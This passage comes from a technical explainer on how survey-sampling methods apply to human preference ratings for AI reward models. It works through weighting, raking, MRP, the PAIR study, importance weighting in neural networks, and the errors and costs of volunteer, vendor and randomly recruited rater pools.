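| France | 505 | 225 | 6.5 | 39 | 39 |

The French subset improves the age balance by leaving out younger people rather than adding older ones. It therefore gives a less biased estimate for France as a whole, but no new information about what older French people prefer.

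Repeated judgments by the same rater make averages over prompts more precise. Raters completed a median of 26 conversations and made a median of 67 judgments. If all 39 older French raters made 67 judgments on different prompts, and the intraclass correlation were 0.05, the effective sample size would be about 600 and the margin of error 4 points. Community Alignment can therefore support estimates of average preferences for countries and for some fairly small groups within them, to the extent that the volunteers are typical. Most individual prompts have too few raters for such estimates.

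### D3CODE

Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *D3CODE*, recruited a similar number of people but spread them over many more countries. They used an online survey pool and aimed for at least 500 people in each of eight regions. Within each region, men, women and people aged 18 to 30 could each make up at most 60% of raters, and at least 15% had to be 50 or older. The final pool missed the target for older raters in two regions, reaching only 10% in Sub-Saharan Africa and 13% in Latin America.

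These quotas applied to regions, so the mix within a country could vary. About two thirds of the raters in China were aged 30 to 50, while 72% of those in Vietnam were 30 or younger. Chinese raters found the comments least offensive, and the 2023 study of these raters suggests this could reflect local norms or the pool's unusual age mix.

Each region has between 516 and 554 raters, enough for a margin of about 4 points with one judgment per person. But the raters don't represent the regions' populations. Canadians make up 69% of the North American raters but only about 11% of the combined population of Canada and the United States. If Canadians and Americans differed by 10 points on some question, this overrepresentation would bias the regional estimate by almost 6 points. Of the 21 countries, only India, with 444 raters, has the 385 needed for a margin of 5 points. South Korea has 43, for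 a margin of 15.

D3CODE also can't show how regions differ on a single comment. Each comment has at least three raters from every region, and majorities of three are unreliable when people are divided. Davani and colleagues list comments that the majority found offensive in four regions and inoffensive in the other four. If opinion were evenly split in every region, chance alone would produce this four-four split for 27% of comments with three raters per region.

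Chance may also explain much of the measured disagreement between regions. For comments that mention social groups, the standard deviation of the eight regional majorities averaged 0.47. If each majority counts as either 0 or 1, eight coin flips would give about the same figure. People clearly disagree about these comments, but we would need many more raters per comment to tell whether the disagreement follows regional lines.

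## Weighting judgments to match a population

Zhang and colleagues balanced their French subset by leaving out younger raters, which also discarded their judgments. A developer can instead keep everyone and count some judgments for more than others. A *post-stratification weight* is a group's share of the target population divided by its share of the pool:

w = population share / pool share

In the two-group example, each group is half of the population, but group A makes up 80% of the pool. Group A's weight is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and group B's is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. In a pool of 1,000, 560 of the 800 raters from group A and 40 of the 200 from group B choose the first answer. The raw share choosing the first answer is 60%. The weighted count is 560 × 0.625 + 40 × 2.5 = 450 out of a total weight of 1,000, or 45%, which is the true share.

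If workloads differ between groups, the pool share must be calculated from judgments, not raters. Suppose raters from group A make 100 judgments each and those from group B make 50. Group B supplies 11% of the judgments and needs a weight of 4.5. The weights of 0.625 and 2.5 would give an estimate of 53%, with the wrong answer still ahead.

### The cost in precision

Weighting makes an estimate depend more heavily on fewer people. If answers vary equally in every group, with variance σ², the variance of a weighted average of independent answers is σ² × Σw²/(Σw)². Setting this equal to σ²/n and solving for n gives a formula named after the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

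effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

The formula for the effective sample size after weighting is the same as the one for the effective number of raters, with weights in place of workloads. When the 80/20 pool of 1,000 raters is weighted to an even split, the effective sample size is 1,000²/(800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5²) = 640, or 64% of the raters.

| Group B's share of the pool | Weight for A | Weight for B | Effective sample size per 1,000 raters |
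|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 0.625 | 2.5 | 640 |
| 5% | 0.53 | 10 | 190 |
| 1% | 0.51 | 50 | 40 |

In the bottom row, ten people determine half of the result.

Kish's formula is a rule of thumb because it assumes that weights are unrelated to answers. In the two-group example, the weighted estimate from 1,000 raters is actually as precise as one from about 930 randomly drawn people. Fixing each group's share removes the variation that comes from drawing the groups in random proportions, which is large when their preferences differ by 50 points. The full 36% loss occurs only when both groups have the same preference share, in which case there is no bias for weighting to correct.

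Weighting can therefore increase the total error in a small pool. When judgments are split nearly evenly, weighting an 80/20 pool reduces that error only if the pool has more than about 39 raters for a 20-point difference between the groups, 156 for a 10-point difference, and 625 for a 5-point difference.

### Raters who are unlike the rest of their group

A weighted estimate converges on the population's true figure if the raters from each group choose the first answer as often as their group as a whole would. If 40% of the pool's group B members choose it but only 20% of group B as a whole would, weighting gives 55% instead of the true 45%, the same wrong majority as a quota. The remaining bias of 10 points limits the effective sample size to about 25 people, however many raters the developer adds.

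Weighting can also increase the bias. Suppose groups A and B each make up half the population, but the rater pool is 80% A and 20% B. Within each group, half the people prefer the first answer, so the true figure is 50%. If the few members of group B who volunteer choose the first answer 90% of the time, the raw estimate is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%, and the weighted estimate is 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%.

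So the developer has to weight by the right traits. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) explain in *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* that selection bias arises when people's willingness to do a labeling task is correlated with the labels they give. For example, cyclists annoyed by cars in bike lanes may be more willing than others to label photos of possible violations, and more likely to see a violation. Weighting by age and gender corrects for the excess of cyclists only to the extent that cycling is correlated with those traits. To correct for it directly, the developer would have to ask raters whether they cycle and find out what share of the population does. Raters would also have to answer truthfully, and some crowdworkers give false personal details to protect their privacy.

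Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) adjusted polling data from the 2012 US presidential campaign for demographics and then for party affiliation. The second adjustment showed that much of the apparent movement in the polls came from changes in how readily Democrats and Republicans responded. When one candidate's supporters become 10% less likely to respond, a tied race appears to shift by about 2.5 points, as in the illustration of the 2016 polls. Weighting by gender and age won't correct this shift if the drop in response is similar across those groups.

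When a group has no raters, its pool share is zero and its weight is undefined. Without raters from group B, the estimate converges on group A's 70%. The developer can merge the missing group with a similar one, but this assumes the two groups agree. Merging B with A would still give 70%.

### Raking

Weighting by several traits at once quickly produces empty cells. The earlier example has 120 combinations of country, gender, age and education, so a pool of 115 raters would leave at least five cells empty. *Raking* avoids this by adjusting the weights to match the population's totals for one trait at a time, repeating until all the totals match. It requires only the totals for each trait, which are easier to find than the size of every combination.

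In this illustration, half the population are women and half are under 40, but a pool of 100 raters has 70 men and 70 people under 40. Each cell shows a group's total weight.

| Step | Younger men | Older men | Younger women | Older women | Men in total | Under 40 in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pool | 50 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 70 | 70 |
| Match gender | 35.7 | 14.3 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 50 | 69 |
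| Match age | 25.9 | 23.1 | 24.1 | 26.9 | 49 | 50 |
| After more rounds | 26.4 | 23.6 | 23.6 | 26.4 | 50 | 50 |

Matching age slightly disturbs the gender balance, so the procedure matches gender again, and the corrections shrink with each round. At the end, each older woman has a weight of 2.64 and each younger man has a weight of 0.53. The 100 raters have an effective sample size of about 72.

Raking makes the totals for gender and age match the population, but not necessarily the combinations of the two. If older women are 30% of this population, their weight of 26.4% after raking is still too low, and checking the gender and age totals would not reveal the error.

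### Multilevel regression and the Xbox polls

In *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, Wang, Rothschild and colleagues (2015) tested a more elaborate correction on a very skewed sample. They polled users of Microsoft's Xbox games console for the last 45 days of the 2012 campaign. Of the 345,858 participants, 93% were men, compared with 47% of voters, and 65% were aged 18 to 29, compared with 19% of voters. The raw responses pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, but Barack Obama won 52% of the two-party vote.

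The same researchers, Gelman, Goel and colleagues, later tried raking on these data. *High-Frequency Polling with Non-Representative Data* reports that matching age, gender, race, education, party and past vote brought the estimates much closer to those of conventional polls, although they still seemed to overstate Obama's support. The chapter also warns that large weights on underrepresented groups make raked estimates unstable. By Kish's formula, correcting the gender balance alone would reduce the effective sample size to about 24% of the respondents. That is about 81,000 for the Xbox sample, but only about 27 for a pool of 115 raters with the same imbalance.

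Both works mainly use *multilevel regression and post-stratification*, or MRP. Wang and colleagues divided voters by gender, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. This made 176,256 cells, about one for every two respondents, so the average response within a cell was useless as an estimate. They instead used a regression model to predict support in each cell from the state's previous vote and an adjustment for each trait. They then averaged the predictions, weighting each cell by its share of voters in the 2008 exit polls.

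The model is "multilevel" because it treats the adjustments for each trait as draws from a common distribution, whose spread it estimates from the data. Where data are scarce, this pulls an estimate towards what similar people prefer. In a simplified version, suppose a cell's traits suggest 55% support, and cells typically differ from such predictions by 10 points. If the cell has two respondents and both support the candidate, the model gives the observed 100% a weight of 2/27 and estimates 58%. If the cell had 100 respondents and 65% support, the weight would be 100/125 and the estimate 63%.

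On the day before the election, the adjusted estimate of Obama's national support was within 0.6 points of the result. The states are a better test, because a single national estimate could be close by luck. Across the 50 states and Washington, D.C., the average error was 2.5 points. The method worked even for women aged 65 and over, whom we would expect to be rare among games console users. It estimated their support for Obama at 49.5%, and the 2012 exit poll found 48.5%.

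MRP can make a prediction for an empty cell, but only by assuming that the cell's members resemble people who share some of their traits. Like simpler weights, it also depends on respondents resembling the other people in their cell. The Xbox respondents apparently did resemble other voters of the same gender, age, party and so on. The large vaccine surveys of 2021 were also weighted, yet they were off by 14 and 17 points.

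Gelman and colleagues say party and past vote were important because they strongly predict how someone will vote. Nobody has found an equally good predictor of which chatbot answer a person will prefer. In the D3CODE ratings of offensiveness, for example, differences between countries explained far less of the variation than differences between individuals. The closest equivalent to a past vote might be a rater's choices on a few reference pairs. To weight by those choices, the developer would need a random sample of the population to judge the same pairs.

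### PAIR, a test of weighting on training data

*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests whether weighting improves a trained model. Its method, Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR), copies judgments from underrepresented groups. The developer calculates post-stratification weights, multiplies them all by a constant and rounds them to whole numbers. In the two-group example, multiplying 0.625 and 2.5 by 1.6 gives 1 and 4, so each judgment from group B would appear four times.

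The researchers started with 3,000 tweets, each labeled by 15 people for offensive language and for hate speech, and randomly kept 12 labels of each kind per tweet. They then simulated a population with two equally common types of people. If a share p of the real raters had called a tweet offensive, type A would do so with probability p − β and type B with probability p + β, with both probabilities kept between 0 and 1. They varied β from 5 to 30 percentage points.

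They built four training sets for each value of β. The last column shows how far a set's labels are from the population's average when β is 30 points, ignoring the limits at 0 and 1.

| Training set | Type A labels per tweet | Type B labels per tweet | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Unbalanced, 9 labels | 6 | 3 | −10 |
| Unbalanced, 12 labels | 9 | 3 | −15 |
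| Adjusted with PAIR | 6 | 3, each used twice | 0 |

The adjusted set has 12 rows per tweet, but copying rows doesn't create new judgments. Kish's formula gives an effective sample size of 12²/(6 × 1² + 3 × 2²) = 8, so a developer who counted 12 would overstate the precision.

Eckman and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on each set and tested it on 500 other tweets. They measured calibration as the average gap between the model's predicted probability and the share of people who had flagged the tweet. For offensive language, the adjusted set gave about the same calibration as the representative one at every value of β. Calibration was worse with the two unbalanced sets, and it got worse still as β grew.

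The sets barely differed in F1, a measure of yes-or-no accuracy that combines the share of flagged tweets that are offensive with the share of offensive tweets that get flagged. If 80% of people find a tweet offensive and the model predicts 70%, the prediction is poorly calibrated, but the model still labels the tweet correctly. A developer who checks a reward model only by how often it picks the majority's answer could miss pool bias in the same way.

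The results for hate speech were unclear. Only 16.7% of the labels were positive, and PAIR improved neither calibration nor F1. For β between 10 and 20 points, the representative set had the worst calibration. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of hate speech combined with the design of the simulation. Part of the explanation is probably that probabilities cannot fall below zero. If none of the real raters flagged a tweet and β is 30 points, type A stays at 0% and type B rises to 30%. A representative pool then averages 15%, although the benchmark is 0%. A pool with fewer type B raters averages closer to the benchmark, even though it is less representative.

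The researchers repeated the experiment on tweets that 40% to 60% of the real raters had flagged, where these limits don't matter. PAIR again improved calibration for offensive language and showed signs of improving it for hate speech. This subset had only 267 tweets for offensive language and 360 for hate speech.

These results show that correcting the mix of labels can correct a model, but they don't show that weighting would fix a real rater pool. The simulation drew its type B labels at random from type B's probabilities, so the raters were typical of their group by design. The developer also knew every rater's type, and nothing else affected how raters labeled a tweet. Eckman and colleagues acknowledge these simplifications and note that they generated each dataset only once.

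### Weights in a training loss

A developer can also put the weights directly into the quantity that training minimizes, called the loss. For a reward model, the weighted loss is

loss = −Σ w × ln(predicted probability of the rater's choice) / Σ w

In the two-group example, weights of 0.625 and 2.5 move the best fit from a lead of 0.41 for the first answer to a deficit of 0.20, which matches the population's split.

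*Learning from Survey Training Samples* (Clémençon, Bertail and Papa, 2019) proves an error bound for a related method, which trains a classifier of limited complexity and weights each example by the inverse of its probability of entering the sample. Compared with equal-probability sampling, the main term of the bound grows by a factor of √κ, where κ is the average probability of entering the sample divided by the smallest one. For the 80/20 pool, κ is 2.5, so the bound for 1,000 raters is about as good as the equal-probability bound for 400. This figure is lower than Kish's 640 because the bound is a worst-case guarantee. The method also requires the developer to know the probabilities, and nobody knows how likely a given person was to volunteer on a website.

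Weighting may have little effect on a large neural network that can fit every judgment if only one rater judges each pair. Whatever a judgment's weight, its contribution to the loss approaches zero as the chosen answer's score rises further above the other's. The network can therefore reduce every contribution at once, without trading one judgment against another. When raters disagree about the same pair, no difference in scores can fit all their judgments, and the weights determine the compromise.

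Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, observed this effect in classifiers. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs and gave one class up to 256 times as much weight as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relationship to that number. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognize paraphrases.

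*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) explains why weighting the examples doesn't change the final model when it has more adjustable parameters than training examples and is trained on squared error. In a linear model, each training step changes the parameters by some combination of the examples, and only one set of parameters reachable in this way fits every example exactly. Training therefore ends at the same parameters whatever the weights. The proof also covers very wide neural networks. A penalty on large parameters lets the weights affect the result only if it is strong enough to make the model fit its training data noticeably worse.

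For classification, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain theoretically why the effect of weights fades, as Byrd and Lipton saw. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute the fading to losses that shrink exponentially as a prediction becomes more confident, and show that weights matter again under losses that shrink more slowly. The usual reward model loss shrinks exponentially. But Zhai and colleagues found that weights also stop mattering under a squared loss, so exponential shrinkage can't be the only cause.

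None of these experiments used reward models, and the results may be less discouraging for preference training than they look. Byrd and Lipton's BERT models with the most extreme weights took over 100 passes to settle, while developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four. PAIR's copies, which are equivalent to whole-number weights, still worked after five passes, probably helped by the conflicting labels on many tweets. The risk is greater for datasets with one rater per prompt, such as Anthropic's and PRISM, particularly if training continues until the model fits nearly every choice. Training for only a few passes doesn't eliminate the risk, since InstructGPT's reward model could overfit in one.

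Byrd and Lipton found that removing examples from one class had a lasting effect, but reducing their weight did not. In the 80/20 pool, a developer could drop 600 of the 800 raters from group A, which would leave 400 people. Weighting gives an effective sample size of 640, so the more reliable method loses more data.

A developer who knows each rater's group could also apply the weights after training, much as MRP does. The reward model would take the rater's group as an input, predict a preference share for each group, and average the predictions by population share. Training can't weaken the effect of these weights because they are applied afterward, although the model still needs enough typical raters from group B to learn what that group prefers. If the groups are equal in size and the model predicts 70% for group A and 20% for group B, the average is 45%. If group B later grows to 60%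 of users, the developer can update the average to 40% without retraining.

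## Three rater pools compared on the same question

Weighting can only correct a pool that the developer has already recruited, so the choice of whom to recruit comes first. In this illustration, a developer wants to know how often a country's adults prefer cautious answers to direct ones. The cautious answer lists exceptions and suggests seeing a professional, while the direct one just gives advice. The developer averages over all the questions about health, money or law that users in that country sent in one month. Each judgment uses a different prompt, drawn at random from that set.

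The developer can choose between three pools:

- Pool A is 40 contractors from a vendor, who make 1,000 judgments each.
- Pool B is 4,000 volunteers who signed up for paid tasks on a website and make ten judgments each.
- Pool C is 400 adults whom a survey organization recruited by writing to random addresses. They make 25 judgments each.

Suppose pools A and B both overstate the preference for caution by 5 percentage points, and pool C overstates it by 1 point. The 5-point error would occur if a group that prefers caution 20 points more often than everyone else were overrepresented by 25 points.

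### From variance to total error

If opinion is about evenly split, the variance of one judgment is 0.25. Lasting differences between raters account for 0.0125 of this, the same intraclass correlation of 0.05 as before. The other 0.2375 includes differences between prompts, which average out along with everything else because no prompt appears twice. The crossed variance formula therefore reduces to

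variance = 0.0125/(number of raters) + 0.2375/(number of judgments)

For pool A, the sampling variance is 0.0125/40 + 0.2375/40,000 = 0.000318. Its square root is 0.0178, so the standard error is 1.8 points. Combining this with the 5-point bias gives a total error of √(5² + 1.8²) = 5.3 points.

| | Pool A | Pool B | Pool C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 40 | 4,000 | 400 |
| Judgments in total | 40,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 |
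| Variance from raters (points²) | 3.13 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| Variance from judgments (points²) | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Standard error (points) | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Bias (points) | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Total error (points) | 5.3 | 5.0 | 1.2 |

Pool C's total error is about a quarter of the other two pools', and it uses a quarter of the judgments. Replacing 40 contractors with 4,000 volunteers cuts the standard error by a factor of six but the total error by only 6%.

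If the true share of adults who prefer cautious answers is 48%, most adults prefer direct ones. Pool B's estimates center on 53% with almost no scatter, so they almost always show a majority for caution. Pool A's estimates do so about 95% of the time. Pool C's estimates center on 49% and wrongly show a majority for caution about 9% of the time.

### When the volunteers would win

Pool B beats pool C if its squared bias plus its variance is smaller than pool C's:

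bias² + 0.09 < 1² + 0.55

This holds when B's bias is below √1.46, or about 1.2 points. Pool A's total error is larger than pool C's whatever A's bias is, because A's standard error alone is larger than C's total error.

The break-even point depends on what we assume about pool C. In the table, each row changes one assumption and keeps the rest.

| Assumption | Pool C's total error (points) | B wins if its bias is below (points) |
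|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Intraclass correlation of 0.17 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Weighting multiplies C's variance by 1.81 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| C has 100 adults instead of 400 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| C has a bias of 2.5 points | 2.6 | 2.6 |

The correlation of 0.17 is the rough estimate from chatbot safety ratings. The factor of 1.81 is the design effect that NORC, an American survey organization, reported for a survey of 1,144 members of its randomly recruited panel. Weighting would also increase pool B's variance, but that variance is too small for the increase to matter.

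The most important assumption is that Pool C has low bias, which random recruitment doesn't guarantee. According to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026), 92% of the panel members sampled for an August 2026 survey responded. The response rate was 3% after accounting for everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it. If people who prefer cautious answers were 10% less likely to take part, the bias would be about 2.5 points.

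The best direct comparison comes from Pew Research Center (2023), which gave the same questionnaire to 29,937 American adults, about half from three randomly recruited panels and half from three suppliers of volunteers. It checked the weighted answers against government figures on 28 subjects, such as voting, health and work. The volunteer samples' average error was twice that of the random panels, a much smaller gap than the fivefold difference in bias between pools B and C. But even if C's bias were half of B's, B would be more accurate only if its bias were below about 0.8 points.

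Other evidence is less favorable to random recruitment. Verasight, a commercial survey company, cites an analysis by Enns and Rothschild of 355 surveys before the 2020 US election. All 81 random samples overestimated Joe Biden's share of the vote, and their average raw error was 6%, higher than that of the volunteer samples. A 6-point bias would make pool C the worst of the three. Nobody has published a similar check for preferences between chatbot answers, and it isn't obvious that accuracy on voting or health questions predicts accuracy on how many people like a cautious reply.

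A developer should also find out how a "representative" sample was recruited. YouGov (2026) says it selected the respondents to one of its American polls from its opt-in panel to be representative of adult citizens. Such a sample resembles pool B with quotas and weights. The 15,000 people YouGov recruited for Zhang and colleagues were probably a sample of this kind too.

### Single pairs and small groups

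All three designs give the developer only one judgment per pair, and a single judgment isn't a reliable record of even one person's view. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and favored the same answer both times in 68% of cases.

The developer could instead ask all 400 members of pool C to judge the same 25 pairs. The margin of error for each pair would then be 4.9 points, plus any bias on that pair. But the average would cover only 25 prompts, so its standard error would rise from 0.7 points to 4.5 points if preference shares vary across prompts as much as in the earlier crossed design.

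Pool A is nearly useless for measuring a group that makes up 2% of adults, because a random 40 people would include nobody from the group 45% of the time. Pool C would include about eight members, whose 200 judgments give a standard error of 5.2 points for the group's average. Pool B would include about 80 members, with a standard error of 2.1 points. If the biases of 1 point for pool C and 5 points for pool B also apply within the group, the total errors are 5.3 and 5.4 points, so the random sample loses its advantage.

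Pew Research Center notes that reaching enough members of small groups is particularly costly for panels recruited by address, and that suppliers of volunteers advertise their ability to provide them. Researchers can avoid this problem by selecting groups from a large existing panel, such as the University of Southern California's, which has about 15,000 members according to the Center for Economic and Social Research's *Understanding America Study* (2024). A 2% group would have about 300 members in that panel, and around 225 would respond at the usual participation rate of 70 to 80%. With 25 judgments each, they would give a standard error of 1 point.

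### Measuring the bias with an audit sample

A developer who already has pool A or B can estimate its bias by giving a random subset of the pairs to a small random sample of adults and subtracting the sample's average from the pool's average.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point bias at the usual 5% significance level, the bias must be 2.8 times the standard error of the difference. Of this, 1.96 is the threshold for significance, and the other 0.84 is the extra distance needed to pass it four times in five. The standard error can therefore be at most 5/2.8 = 1.785 points. If the pool's average is known exactly, the number of independent judgments needed is

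n = 0.25/0.01785² ≈ 785

Asking each person for several judgments reduces the number of people but increases the number of judgments, because of the design effect.

| Judgments per person | Design effect | People needed | Judgments in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 785 | 785 |
| 10 | 1.45 | 114 | 1,140 |
| 25 | 2.2 | 70 | 1,750 |

A weighting loss like NORC's would multiply these numbers by about 1.8. Allowing for pool B's own standard error raises the 785 only to about 808, but pool A's standard error of 1.8 points already uses up the whole allowance. Even polling the entire country would therefore give only about an 80% chance of showing that the vendor's recruitment is biased, rather than that these 40 contractors differ from the population by chance. An audit can still show that the 40 differ, which is what matters for the data they produced.

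The audit should compare its results with the pool's average over all its prompts. Using only the pool's judgments on the audited pairs would match the prompts exactly, but each of those pairs has just one judgment from the pool, and the scatter in those judgments outweighs the benefit of matching. With the earlier variances, an audit with one judgment per person would need about 1,260 judgments for the matched comparison, instead of 785.

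Detecting a bias is easier than measuring it accurately. With 785 independent judgments, the margin of error on the difference is 3.5 points, so an observed gap of 5 points is compatible with a bias anywhere from 1.5 to 8.5 points. Detecting a 1-point bias would take 25 times as many judgments, or about 19,600. An audit of 785 judgments can't establish whether pool B's bias is below the 1.2-point break-even, and a sample large enough to do so would be more informative than pool C.

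The audit's average has a standard error of 1.8 points. If the audit sample is nearly unbiased, it estimates the population's average much better than the pool's 40,000 judgments do. Subtracting the measured bias from the pool's average gives the audit's average again, so it doesn't combine the two sources. The large pool is still useful for training a reward model, which needs judgments on many different prompts, but a developer who only wants the average could have bought the audit alone.

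Biases on different subjects can cancel in the average, so the developer may also want to audit health, money and law separately. Detecting a 5-point bias would take 785 independent judgments per subject.

Part of the gap may come from measurement error, meaning inaccurate recorded answers, rather than from who is in the pool. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) cites research that found considerable measurement error in surveys of online volunteers. Suppose 70% of both populations prefer the cautious answer, but volunteers choose at random in 20% of their judgments. The pool then records 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66%, a 4-point gap with no difference in preferences. Better attention checks would fix that gap, while recruiting different people might not. But if both groups are equally careless, the audit won't detect the problem.

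### What the pools would cost

The price of each pool depends mainly on how long a judgment takes. At one minute per judgment, the time assumed for the million pairs, pools A and B each need 667 hours of work and pool C needs 167.

Zhang and colleagues report $28 to $90 an hour for their vendor's raters. At those rates, the total for pool A is about $19,000 to $60,000.

Volunteers cost less. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) paid Prolific workers £9 (about $12) an hour, and *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) paid about $18. At these rates, pool B costs $8,000 to $12,000 before any platform fees. Discarding unreliable workers can more than double this. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how people interpret "they", crowdworkers nominally cost $40.98 per 100 examples. The researchers had to pay everyone but used only the workers they judged reliable,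 which raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. The same loss would raise pool B's cost to between $18,000 and $27,000.

For pool C, the Center for Economic and Social Research charges $3 per respondent per minute for the first 500 people and $2.50 after that, plus a $2,000 fee. Surveying 400 people for 25 minutes would cost 400 × 25 × $3 + $2,000 = $32,000. About a third of the basic rate goes to respondents, and the rest covers recruitment, software, staff and tablets for people without internet access. RAND's *American Parents Panel Pricing* gives a higher price of $25,250 for a ten-minute survey of 500 parents, or about $5 per respondent per minute. At that rate, pool C would cost about $50,000, though parents of school-age children may be harder to recruit than adults in general.

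| | Pool A | Pool B | Pool C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total price | $19,000–60,000 | $8,000–12,000 | $32,000–50,000 |
| Price per judgment | $0.47–1.50 | $0.20–0.30 | $3.20–5.05 |
| Total error (points) | 5.3 | 5.0 | 1.2 |

A judgment from pool C costs at least ten times as much as one from pool B, but the developer needs far fewer of them. At the Californian panel's rates, $12,000 would buy ten judgments from each of 333 people. With a 1-point bias, their total error would be 1.4 points, compared with 5.0 points for the 4,000 volunteers for the same total price.

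Most of the money spent on pool B achieves very little. A thousand volunteers making one judgment each would cost $200 to $300 at the same hourly rates and have a total error of 5.2 points. If that error is acceptable, the developer should buy only the small volunteer sample.

An audit is also cheap compared with the data it checks. At the Californian rates, paying 114 people to make ten judgments each would cost about $5,400. To check a single pair, the developer could add a question to a survey shared with other clients. RAND's *Omnibus Surveys FAQ* lists $2,000 per simple question on its American Life Panel, although a question with two long chatbot answers might not count as simple.

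Comparing longer answers would cost much more. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare long answers to deliberately difficult questions about a source document. Choosing between two answers took 419 seconds, about seven minutes. At that pace, every pool would cost roughly seven times as much, and pool C's 25 judgments would take each person almost three hours. The Understanding America Study tells new members to expect about one survey a month, lasting at most 30 minutes. Each person could therefore make four such judgments a month and would need seven months to finish all 25. The developer could get the same 10,000 judgments in one month by asking 2,500 people for four each, and the extra raters would also lower the standard error from 0.7 to 0.5 points.
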